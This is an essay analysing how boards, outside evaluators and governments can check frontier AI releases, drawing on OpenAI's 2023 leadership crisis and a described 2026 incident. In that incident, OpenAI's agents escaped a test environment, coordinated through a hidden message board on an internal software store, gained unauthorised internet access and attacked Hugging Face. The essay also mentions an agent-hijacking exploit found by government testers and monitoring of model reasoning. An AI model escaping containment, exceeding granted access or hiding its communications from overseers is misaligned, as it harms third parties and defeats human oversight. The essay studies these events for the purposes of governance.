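A company can meet these requirements without giving its directors a vote on any release. Signatories promise to go ahead only if they have found a model's risks acceptable, but the code lets each company choose who judges this. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have appropriate access without specifying what that means in practice, so European officials may face the same argument OpenAI is having with its critics.

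### Licensed private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private regulators that a government would authorise and oversee. Developers could choose to join one, and it would certify those that met a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits for damages over their customers' misuse of their models. Several regulators would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance.

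Ball wants these bodies to supervise whole companies instead of individual models. Developers update models almost weekly, so a rule tied to one model may soon be out of date. A regulator that reviewed a company's whole approach to safety could also examine models used only by staff, which most powers over releases do not cover.

Calder's figures suggest that such a regulator could enforce only demands that cost a company less than protection from lawsuits is worth. Calder's own expected loss from releasing Heron was $100 million, so if lawsuits account for all of it, protection from them is worth about that much. If the regulator demands another month of testing that costs $30 million, Calder should agree. But if the regulator refuses to certify any company that releases Heron, Calder would have to give up $400 million to keep protection worth $100 million, so it would leave the scheme and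 launch.

The protection could also hurt people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified model. They might be unable to recover damages from the developer, so they would depend heavily on the regulator having done its job. Developers might also join whichever regulator had the weakest requirements. Ball recognises the risk of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. A government could turn certification into a true veto by requiring it before a release, but Ball prefers a voluntary scheme, partly because it would have to compete with the existing system.

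### Objections to outside control

Opponents argue that governments are too slow. Reasoning models gain much of their ability from extra training after the main training run, and Ball observes that many legal thresholds written before these models arrived would not have covered them, even though they were plainly at the frontier. He also expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so a rule that covers three companies today may soon cover dozens.

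Supporters can answer that a regulator with broad powers doesn't need a new rule for every model. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data less than two weeks after a leak from ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The case shows that a government can act quickly when it already has the authority and a clear problem. But the order concerned privacy and a product that had been available for months, which leaves open whether officials could judge a biological risk before a launch.

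Officials may also lack the expertise to recognise a dangerous model. The best evidence against this comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The government team found something OpenAI had missed, but it had OpenAI's cooperation and was testing a released product, and it is harder to decide whether an entire model is too dangerous to release.

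Expert outsiders can also run out of time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. More staff and longer visits would help, but more visitors would also give thieves more targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believed that they had reached no sensitive information. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit access, but they also have an obvious interest in overstating the risk.

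Political control can make outside review stricter or looser for reasons that have little to do with risk. A government could use its power to block dangerous models against models it simply dislikes. China requires developers of many public chatbots to complete a security assessment and register before launch, and it also requires the content to uphold "core socialist values". A government may also be too permissive. Crowell & Moring contrast the Trump administration's June 2026 order for voluntary government review of models before release with its endorsement of self-policing in September.

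Legislators can reduce this danger by allowing a refusal only for severe, specified harms, requiring written reasons for it, and letting courts overturn it. They can also let the company's board keep its own veto, so that a check remains if the government is permissive. If a well-informed board let through 4 per cent of dangerous models, as in the invented example, an outside reviewer who caught half of those would cut the share to 2 per cent. The reviewer would probably need evidence the board did not have.

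Borders also limit outside control, and that limit is harder to fix. If the Commission restricts Heron in Europe, Calder can keep selling it elsewhere, and someone in another country can use it to plan an attack that affects Europeans. Developers may change a model everywhere to keep access to a large market, or they may launch it later in Europe. Cooperation between governments would help, and OpenAI already has voluntary testing agreements with the American and British institutes, but neither agreement covers developers in countries that do not take part. Calder's board can stop Heron everywhere at once, but it has no power over the company's rivals.

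### The arrangements compared

The table uses OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's internal arrangements and the European Commission as its examples, since powers differ between companies and countries.

| Arrangement | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Can it stop a release? | Who can remove the holder | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee (OpenAI) | Members of the Safety and Security Committee | The committee's own concern, even without a breach of the rules | Yes, if it acts in time | The Foundation's board | An outline of its powers, but not its contract or voting rules |
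| Leadership with a safety officer (Anthropic) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A Risk Report or a planned release | Yes | The board can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company that employs the officer | Risk Reports, with redactions |
| Trust-elected board (Anthropic) | The directors, a majority of whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects | A board meeting, or a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Yes, by overruling the chief executive; the trust cannot do so itself | The trust, for the directors it elects | The directors' names and the published policy |
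| Embedded assessor | Outside researchers | An agreement with the developer | No | The developer, by not renewing the agreement | Findings the agreement lets them publish, after redactions |
| Auditor | An outside firm or evaluator | A legal duty, or a promise such as the White House accord | No, unless a law makes its approval a condition of release | Usually the developer that hired it | Whatever the law or the contract makes public |
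| Government (European Commission) | The Commission | Evidence of a breach or a serious risk | Yes, but only in the EU and often after launch | The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, and EU courts can annul its decisions | The legal grounds in advance, and any withdrawal when it happens |

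## Whether the board learns enough, and early enough

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release only if its members learn of a possible problem with the model before customers have it. Former directors say that in 2022 they heard about some releases late and got inaccurate accounts of safety reviews. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the people running OpenAI's response did not understand the warning signs themselves.

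Some of the evidence about 2022 comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in 2024, accusing the company, Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, jurors watched recorded depositions by two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner and other former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The dismissal neither confirms nor refutes Toner's account of whether Altman kept his directors informed.

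### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". The experience led her to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reported that she described a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were also directors, so her complaint is that management did not tell the directors outside it.

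Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after she left, replied in The Economist that year that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that the model behind it, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. They disputed the importance of the launch more than her account of how she heard about it.

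Taylor and Summers have a point. Hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to become so popular, and fully informed directors would probably have let it go ahead. But directors can't judge whether a release is minor if they don't know about it, and the present rules might not have ensured that they were told. OpenAI's promise to brief the committee covers "major model releases", as Peters reported for The Verge. Executives who saw ChatGPT as a research project built on an existing model could have left it out of those briefings in good faith. A list of every planned release, with a line or two on each, would take leadership very little time and let the committee decide for itself which ones were major.

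### The safety board shared with Microsoft

The Deployment Safety Board is a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviews new models before release, not a board of directors. On paper, it had something close to an approval right over GPT-4, but Microsoft tested a version of the model on the public in India before the panel reviewed it.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about this test, which Microsoft ran through its Bing search engine. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported that Campbell and the two former directors all said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes.

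Microsoft corroborated Campbell's account of the missed review. In 2024 it at first denied to The New York Times that the test had used an OpenAI model. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the panel had approved the test only afterwards.

How the directors found out about the missed review is less certain. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, and that neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the missed review during the meeting. If so, the outside directors learned by chance about a breach of the company's main release check.

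A right to reverse OpenAI's decisions would not have stopped the Indian test, because Microsoft ran it. The directors would have needed a contract barring Microsoft from using a model until the panel cleared it, and someone to check that Microsoft complied. An approval right inside a company has the same weakness. It protects directors if a model stays off the market until they approve it, but not if a team can launch without asking and nobody notices for weeks.

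### What Altman told directors about GPT-4

The most serious allegation is that Altman gave directors false information. Hagey reported that when the board discussed three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4 in the winter of 2022, Altman said the Deployment Safety Board had approved all three. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

A second dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said this model did not need the panel's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this. Altman had told Murati, not the board, but outside directors later heard about it while they were considering whether to dismiss him.

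Both accounts come from Hagey's reporting, and Altman's general disagreement with Toner presumably extends to the first. Both statements could also have been honest mistakes. A chief executive who had heard that a review went well might believe that the panel had approved everything, and Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers. Whether he was mistaken or dishonest matters less for oversight than for judging Altman, because directors who relied on either statement would have been wrong in both cases.

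Toner's request for proof is the most useful detail in the first account. She could check what Altman had said against a record of the approvals without having to understand or test the three additions herself. This kind of check works when a company has a definite procedure and writes down the results, but it works less well on a judgment such as whether safeguards are "sufficient". In Lopatto's account, Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. She described the methods of OpenAI's safety board as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

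These cases all predate the committee and OpenAI's first safety framework, so they do not show that leadership withholds information from the committee now. But the committee still gets its briefings from leadership, and Altman is still the chief executive, so its members have good reason to ask for the records as well as the summary.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face signs

OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment before attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. The first warning signs came about two months earlier, when agents began leaving one another messages in a software store on OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* together show fairly clearly who noticed what.

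| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the improvised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff, who decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after the software store failed | The leaders of the response, who did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant |
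| 8 July | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests; agents regained internet access the same day | The same leaders knew about the rebuilding, but apparently not about the renewed access |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI's security team |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack | The committee, by this date at the latest |

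OpenAI has not published the date on which it first told the committee. The earliest public reference is in its statement of 21 July, where OpenAI (2026) reported "regularly briefing" the committee on new infrastructure controls and their impact. If the committee first heard on 20 or 21 July, that was about eight weeks after the first team saw something wrong and more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began. The committee may have heard earlier about the security incident of 5 July, but there is no public account of that.

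Directors could be briefed late even if executives hid nothing. The leaders handling the incident on 5 July could not have told directors about the message board, because they did not know it existed. Toner complained that Altman knew about the ChatGPT launch and did not tell her. At OpenAI in 2026, however, the information stopped several levels below him, so the committee would have been uninformed even if he had told it everything he knew.

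The committee's later role is only a little clearer. By 24 July OpenAI was saying that its investigation had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", in a statement quoted in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). Four days later it promised to go over the finished review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has not described any questions the committee asked, reports it demanded or orders it gave. Its August summary sets out new safeguards and mentions the pauses in training, but not the committee. It is therefore unclear whether the directors pressed hard for those changes or only listened to presentations.

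Outside investigators could not settle this either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events between 7 and 13 July, so their 91-page report concentrates on the agents' behaviour that week. The most important questions for the board concern what happened before and after it: why the team's observation in May went no further, why staff let the tests continue in June, and when somebody told the directors.

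### Why each handover loses warnings

Suppose the team that notices a warning about Heron, Calder's invented model, must tell the security staff, who tell the leaders of the response, who tell the chief executive, who tells the directors. If 80 per cent of warnings get through each of these four handovers, about 41 per cent reach the board (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The well-informed board in the earlier example spotted the danger in 60 of every 100 models that leadership had wrongly cleared. If the board can spot a danger only after receiving one of these warnings, that number falls to about 25. A direct line that removes two of the handovers would raise it to 38. These figures assume that nobody is dishonest or especially careless, and that each group handles a warning correctly four times in five.

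The calculation assumes that each handover fails independently. In a real company, the same deadline or way of thinking may lead every group to dismiss the same warnings, and then cutting the number of handovers would help less. At OpenAI, the directors might have reacted to the June alert as the on-call staff did. A message board run by software agents may have looked like a curiosity to anyone who had not seen what it could lead to.

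### A model that nobody planned to release

A check before release would not have stopped the attack. OpenAI described the main model as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, so leadership would have had no release decision to bring to the committee. OpenAI did offer the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public, but that model's agents took part in the attack during an internal test with reduced safeguards. A committee that carefully examined the public version would have learned about a model with more safeguards than the one in the test.

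Toner drew a similar lesson that July, telling Forlini that the public needed to see how AI companies use their own AI internally, "not just testing before they release products". Laws can also leave out internal use. European incident-reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

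Even so, the committee's power to demand safeguards probably let it insist that OpenAI monitor the tests. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The company already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. A director could have asked which activities had no monitoring, and why, without predicting an escape.

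Directors are useful here mainly before an emergency. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. No committee can meet that fast, and making staff wait for one would be a mistake. Directors can insist on such a rule, ask for a record of each time staff used it, and find out whether anyone overruled the staff.

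The decision to resume testing was a better opportunity for the board. OpenAI opened the security incident on 5 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. If the committee had required a short written report before staff could restart any test that had caused a serious security incident, someone would have had to explain what the agents had been doing. That person might have asked other teams whether they had seen anything similar, and the team from May could have answered. This might still have failed, but three days' delay and a few questions would have been minor compared with the weeks of disruption that followed.

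OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It has not explained when, if ever, a concern must reach the committee.

### Staff and experts of the committee's own

Critics had asked for more resources for the committee months before the attack. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee a company with thousands of employees by themselves. The group wanted the committee to have "full-time staff and consulting experts", to show that OpenAI meant it to be "more than a rubber stamp". It also called for a new independent director with relevant expertise and for publication of the written consent that defines the committee's powers.

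The nonprofit already has a strong claim to information. Not For Private Gain points out that it must have access to what it needs to advance its mission, including the company's advanced research, models and employees. This is potentially much broader than the chair's right to observe the company's board meetings. But using that access takes time. A director with another full-time job can request a test result before a launch, but can hardly spend every week reading incident logs and talking to engineers. A small staff could do that, and could tell the directors which two pages of a 200-page report to read.

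The expense would be small for a frontier developer. Five specialists at $1 million each would cost Calder's committee $5 million a year, or 1.25 per cent of the $400 million that Calder expects to earn from Heron alone. Making them independent would be harder. Specialists on loan from the company would expect to return to it, and might not want to embarrass a future manager. People hired from outside would need several months to learn which of the company's systems mattered, and executives might treat them as intruders. The committee would at least need to choose the specialists, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them.

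OpenAI does not appear to have given the committee such a staff. By mid-November 2026 it had announced none, and no news report had described any. The committee may have advisers that OpenAI has not disclosed. It can presumably also ask the company's employees for help, but they work for the chief executive. Constantin describes a dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which makes it even less clear who prepares the committee's evidence.

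The critics got a director with relevant expertise when Paul Christiano joined in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance in a critical moment". He also wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at about 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates.

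A committee member with those views is unlikely to accept a reassuring summary without asking questions, and Christiano can follow a technical answer. This should help most in cases like the June alert, where the directors needed to recognise that something odd was also dangerous. It helps less when nobody sends the committee the alert. Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee could apply that standard to its own work by publishing what it asked for and what it decided.

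Not For Private Gain proposed something close to this in private form. Under its proposal, the attorneys general would require written records, made at the time, of the committee's conclusions on important decisions such as releases. The records would need to show that members had considered only the mission. They would also show what evidence the members had seen and when, which is missing from public accounts of the Hugging Face incident. Lawyers might make the records bland, but even a bland record with a date and a list of documents would be better than nothing.

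### Hearing from evaluators and employees directly

The committee could also commission outside evaluators. When OpenAI's leadership commissions an investigation, it decides which dates and questions the investigators cover. If the committee had hired METR and Redwood, it could have told them to start with the first sign in May and trace who had passed it on, and it could have met them without executives present. A committee that relies on evaluators' reports, as the White House accord intends, should also ask what the evaluators could not examine.

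Evaluators in turn need to talk to employees. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that staff "help you find your blind spots". The team that saw the message board in May could have told an evaluator about something missing from the official incident records of early July. If the evaluator can interview only people management has approved, that team may not be among them.

Employees can take concerns directly to directors, as someone apparently did about the test in India. But to approach a director in person, an employee must recognize the director, be in the same building and be willing to take the risk. Most people with a half-formed worry will not do that. They may be much more willing to message the committee's own lawyer, if the company has promised not to punish them for it and the committee can enforce that promise.

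In October 2026, the three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote directly to the committee, among others, to warn that colleagues had become afraid to speak. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Tomek Korbak as the technical contact for METR. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that freedom to raise concerns is itself "an essential safety mechanism". They denied leaking to the press and said they believed their dealings with outsiders had been part of their jobs. Outsiders can't tell from the letter whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

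Their colleagues' reaction matters to the committee either way. The three employees say Mikita Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives while he was doing it, and he lost his job anyway. An engineer who hears that may conclude that knowing a director offers little protection. The company legitimately needs to keep some information secret, so Korbak and colleagues asked it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A rule for speaking to the committee could be much simpler. Directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so OpenAI would lose very little by letting any employee tell them anything.

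California law provides part of such a channel. Under SB 53, large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report serious dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly summary may be soon enough for an ordinary complaint, but in the Hugging Face case, a report filed in late May could have reached directors as late as August, well after the attack. The law refers to the developer's own directors, which at OpenAI most naturally means the board of OpenAI Group. Zico Kolter should see the reports as an observer there, but other members of his committee who do not sit on that board would depend on him to pass them on.

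### Reviewing models before the company uses them

Many supporters of stronger oversight would hold the review earlier, at internal deployment instead of at release. OpenAI's own safety reviews before staff use a model are a step in that direction. If the committee saw those reviews, it would learn about a model months before customers got it and could ask for changes while they were easier to make.

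This would still have been too late for the Hugging Face incident. The agents left their first message on 12 May, during training, and the attack took place during a research evaluation, before OpenAI would have asked whether staff should use the prototype for ordinary work. Developers also have to test a model to learn how dangerous it is, so directors can't demand the results of a hacking test before they approve it. They can only ask whether the test environment would contain a model much more capable than the last one.

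Directors could approve a few conditions that apply to every risky run and require a report whenever staff want an exception, because a frontier developer runs far too many experiments for a committee to vote on each one. OpenAI now has a suitable rule, which requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models like Astra, the rule also covers all other use with tools. If leadership needed the committee's agreement to loosen that rule, the directors would learn about the most dangerous experiments before they began, without reading about the thousands of others.

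## Whether a board's refusal can survive pressure from executives, staff and investors

A committee that halts a release must then hold to its decision while executives, employees and investors press it to give way. The main evidence about how well OpenAI's directors can do that comes from November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman and agreed to take him back within five days. This is only indirect evidence about a release veto, because the directors were using the most drastic power a board has and were not blocking a model's release.

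### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit then had six directors: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Investors had put billions of dollars into the business the nonprofit controlled, but could not elect or remove the directors.

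On Friday 17 November, the other four directors fired Altman on a video call. The only reason they gave in their public statement was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said had made it harder for them to do their job. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They removed Brockman from the board but asked him to stay at the company. He resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft, the largest investor, had about one minute's notice, according to Neuron Makers' *Five Days*, an online history of the episode.

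On Saturday, Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI executives pressed the directors to reverse Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances, safety or security. By evening the board was asking Altman to come back. He posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and many employees reposted the message with a heart. Several sources told Heath and Davis, in *Turmoil at OpenAI*, that the hearts showed the board who would leave with him. In a 2026 New Yorker profile, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Altman describes running a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house and spending more than twelve hours a day on calls.

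The talks failed on Sunday. Murati had sided with Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed it, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations. Patel and Heath reported that as the day went on, Nadella sounded less sure that Altman would join Microsoft, and that Altman still wanted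 his old job back.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor as chair, former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The departing directors won some concessions, as D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

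### How staff and investors got their way

After Altman and Brockman lost their seats on OpenAI's board, four directors remained. Three of them still had a majority when Sutskever changed his mind. They gave way because keeping control of the nonprofit could have meant losing almost everyone who worked for its business.

The staff's threat to move to Microsoft was believable because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. Researchers who moved there could have resumed much the same work fairly quickly. The directors' decision was harder because holding out might only have moved the research to a company with no nonprofit controlling it.

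Employees also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed if the company had broken up. One of Heath's sources said that a very large portion of the staff were there because of Altman and Brockman. It's impossible to tell from the number of signatures how many employees signed out of loyalty, how many out of financial interest, and how many because they were uncomfortable being among the few who hadn't. Their motives may not matter much to a future committee, since a walkout does the same damage whatever its cause.

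### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but kept the full report private.

According to the summary of WilmerHale's review, the directors dismissed Altman because trust between him and the board had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had acted quickly and without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems in management and had not foreseen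 that it would destabilise the company. After the review, Altman rejoined the board.

According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not explained how the lawyers concluded that the dismissal was unnecessary, and had not shared the report with staff or the public. The Decoder also reported that Taylor and Summers responded by defending Altman, whom they had found good to work with. The former directors' complaint is reasonable, because OpenAI itself wrote the summary of an investigation into its own chief executive. But the summary fits the directors' own statement about why they acted, since both describe a dispute over Altman's candour and neither mentions a particular model.

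### Toner's later accounts

Toner was slow to explain why the board had fired Altman. In December 2023 she told The Wall Street Journal that the directors had wanted "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023). She also accused the company of an "intimidation tactic" because one of its lawyers had warned that the directors might be breaching their duties if OpenAI collapsed. But she still would not say what Altman had done, as Al-Sibai noted in *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman*.

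Six months after the dismissal, Helen Toner explained it more fully. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her saying that Altman had spent years withholding information from the board and misrepresenting events at the company. In her SRF interview, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she summarized this as two problems. The directors did not get the information they needed to oversee the company, and they could not do the job without trusting its chief executive.

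In November 2026, The Verge's podcast Decoder asked Toner whether she would vote the same way again. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she said that of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful. WilmerHale found that the directors did not foresee the upheaval, which is consistent with Toner's account if they expected anger but did not expect nearly the entire staff to threaten to leave. Toner added that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures and more people involved in the decisions.

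### What a dismissal can teach about a refusal

On one reading, the five days showed that directors' formal authority lasts only until they use it against employees who can leave or investors who can stop funding the company. Neuron Makers concludes that OpenAI's structure existed so that the board could put conscience ahead of commerce, and that the crisis revealed who had the leverage. A committee that halted a valuable release would face the same employees, whose shares are now worth far more, and a company that needs far more of its investors' money.

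Others blame how the directors handled the dismissal. The directors had evidence in about seventy pages of internal messages that Sutskever had assembled, but he sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman, according to thezvi's summary of the New Yorker profile. Staff, investors and even senior executives got only one sentence about candour. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi accepts that the board botched the dismissal but warns readers not to let that distract them from the reasons for it. If the main problem was the poor explanation, a committee that announces a short delay and explains its reasons and the conditions for ending it should meet much less resistance.

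| | Dismissing the chief executive | Halting one release |
|---|---|---|
| While the two sides argue | The company has no settled leader, and staff may leave | The model stays unreleased and most other work continues |
| What opponents need | Someone must reinstate the chief executive | The committee must change its mind, or the board must overrule or replace it, if it can |
| Room for compromise | Little, because he either returns or does not | More tests, stronger filters or fewer users |
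| What the public can judge | The directors' word about private conversations | A stated danger and the condition for ending the halt |

The most important difference between OpenAI's 2023 board dispute and a halted release is the effect of delay. In 2023, each passing day weakened the directors because the company was collapsing. If a committee halts a release, the halt stays in force as long as the committee does nothing, even if staff leave.

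Staff also have less to lose from a veto than from a dismissal. Suppose an employee owns $1 million of shares in Calder, the invented company, which is worth $10 billion. If the committee delays its model Heron for a month at a cost of $30 million, the employee's shares lose about $3,000 in value. Cancelling Heron would cost Calder $400 million and the employee $40,000. A dismissal that drove away much of the staff and halved the company's value would cost the employee $500,000. Few people will threaten to resign over $3,000, though more might if they thought the committee would do the same to every model.

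But a chief executive can turn a small dispute into a large one. If Calder's chief executive threatened to resign unless the committee lifted its month-long hold, employees and investors would have to choose between the committee and the chief executive, much as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, rather than just weigh a month's delay. Before ordering a halt, directors therefore need to know who would run the company if the chief executive left, and whether that person would keep the halt in place.

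A delay also becomes harder to defend as rivals release their own models. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner described the leading developers as "locked in a race" and questioned whether the public could trust a company to think properly about risk with "a competitor breathing down their neck". She was discussing OpenAI's decision that September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which she thought was a good one. That delay had a stated safety reason and did not set off a revolt like the one in 2023. This gives the more hopeful view only weak support, because leadership made the decision and so had no reason to organise opposition to it.

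The committee may also find it hard to explain its refusal well. If Heron's filters fail against one particular method, publishing the method would help attackers. The committee could still name the kind of danger, say roughly how the safeguards failed, and state what would end the hold. It could discuss the details with employees who already have access to them. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem in 2023 because some of their evidence came from executives who still worked under Altman. They could still have prepared an explanation for staff and Microsoft before they acted.

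Employees might even support a refusal in 2026, because many have spent the year dealing with the results of weak safeguards, but they would need to feel able to speak up. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed say it punished them for being outspoken, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

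### Nine directors on both boards

The committee that can halt a release belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, but most of the Foundation's directors also govern the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the October 2025 agreement with California, counts eleven Foundation directors, all of whom except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board. It grades OpenAI as meeting the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

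A director who sits on both the company's board and the Foundation's committee may spend the morning discussing how a new model will help meet the company's sales target, and the afternoon deciding whether to stop that model. The director is supposed to ignore the target in the second meeting. Not For Private Gain argues that even well-informed directors acting in good faith would find it difficult to do so consistently. The annual training that OpenAI promised may remind directors of the rule, but they will still know what a halt would cost the company.

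The overlap also weakens one of the Foundation's ways of enforcing a refusal. If the company's board resisted a halt, the Foundation could in principle replace its directors, but nine of the eleven people voting would be voting on their own seats. Not For Private Gain warns that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and dismiss them becomes effectively meaningless.

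The committee itself may be vulnerable to the same majority. A board can normally change the membership of its committees, and six votes are a majority on this eleven-member board, which includes Altman. If the committee has five members, as OpenAI's announcements suggest, they would need one more director's vote to protect it even if they all agreed. California must receive notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but the published terms do not clearly require notice if the board only replaces the committee's members.

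Some directors also have business interests connected with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, drawing on documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, reports that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips and signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California agreement. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's commercial partners. Altman's holdings in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. A month's delay to one model would hardly affect most of these investments, so they are not strong evidence that anyone would oppose a halt. D'Angelo's shares matter more because he was on the committee's last published list of members, and repeated refusals by the committee might reduce OpenAI's need for chips.

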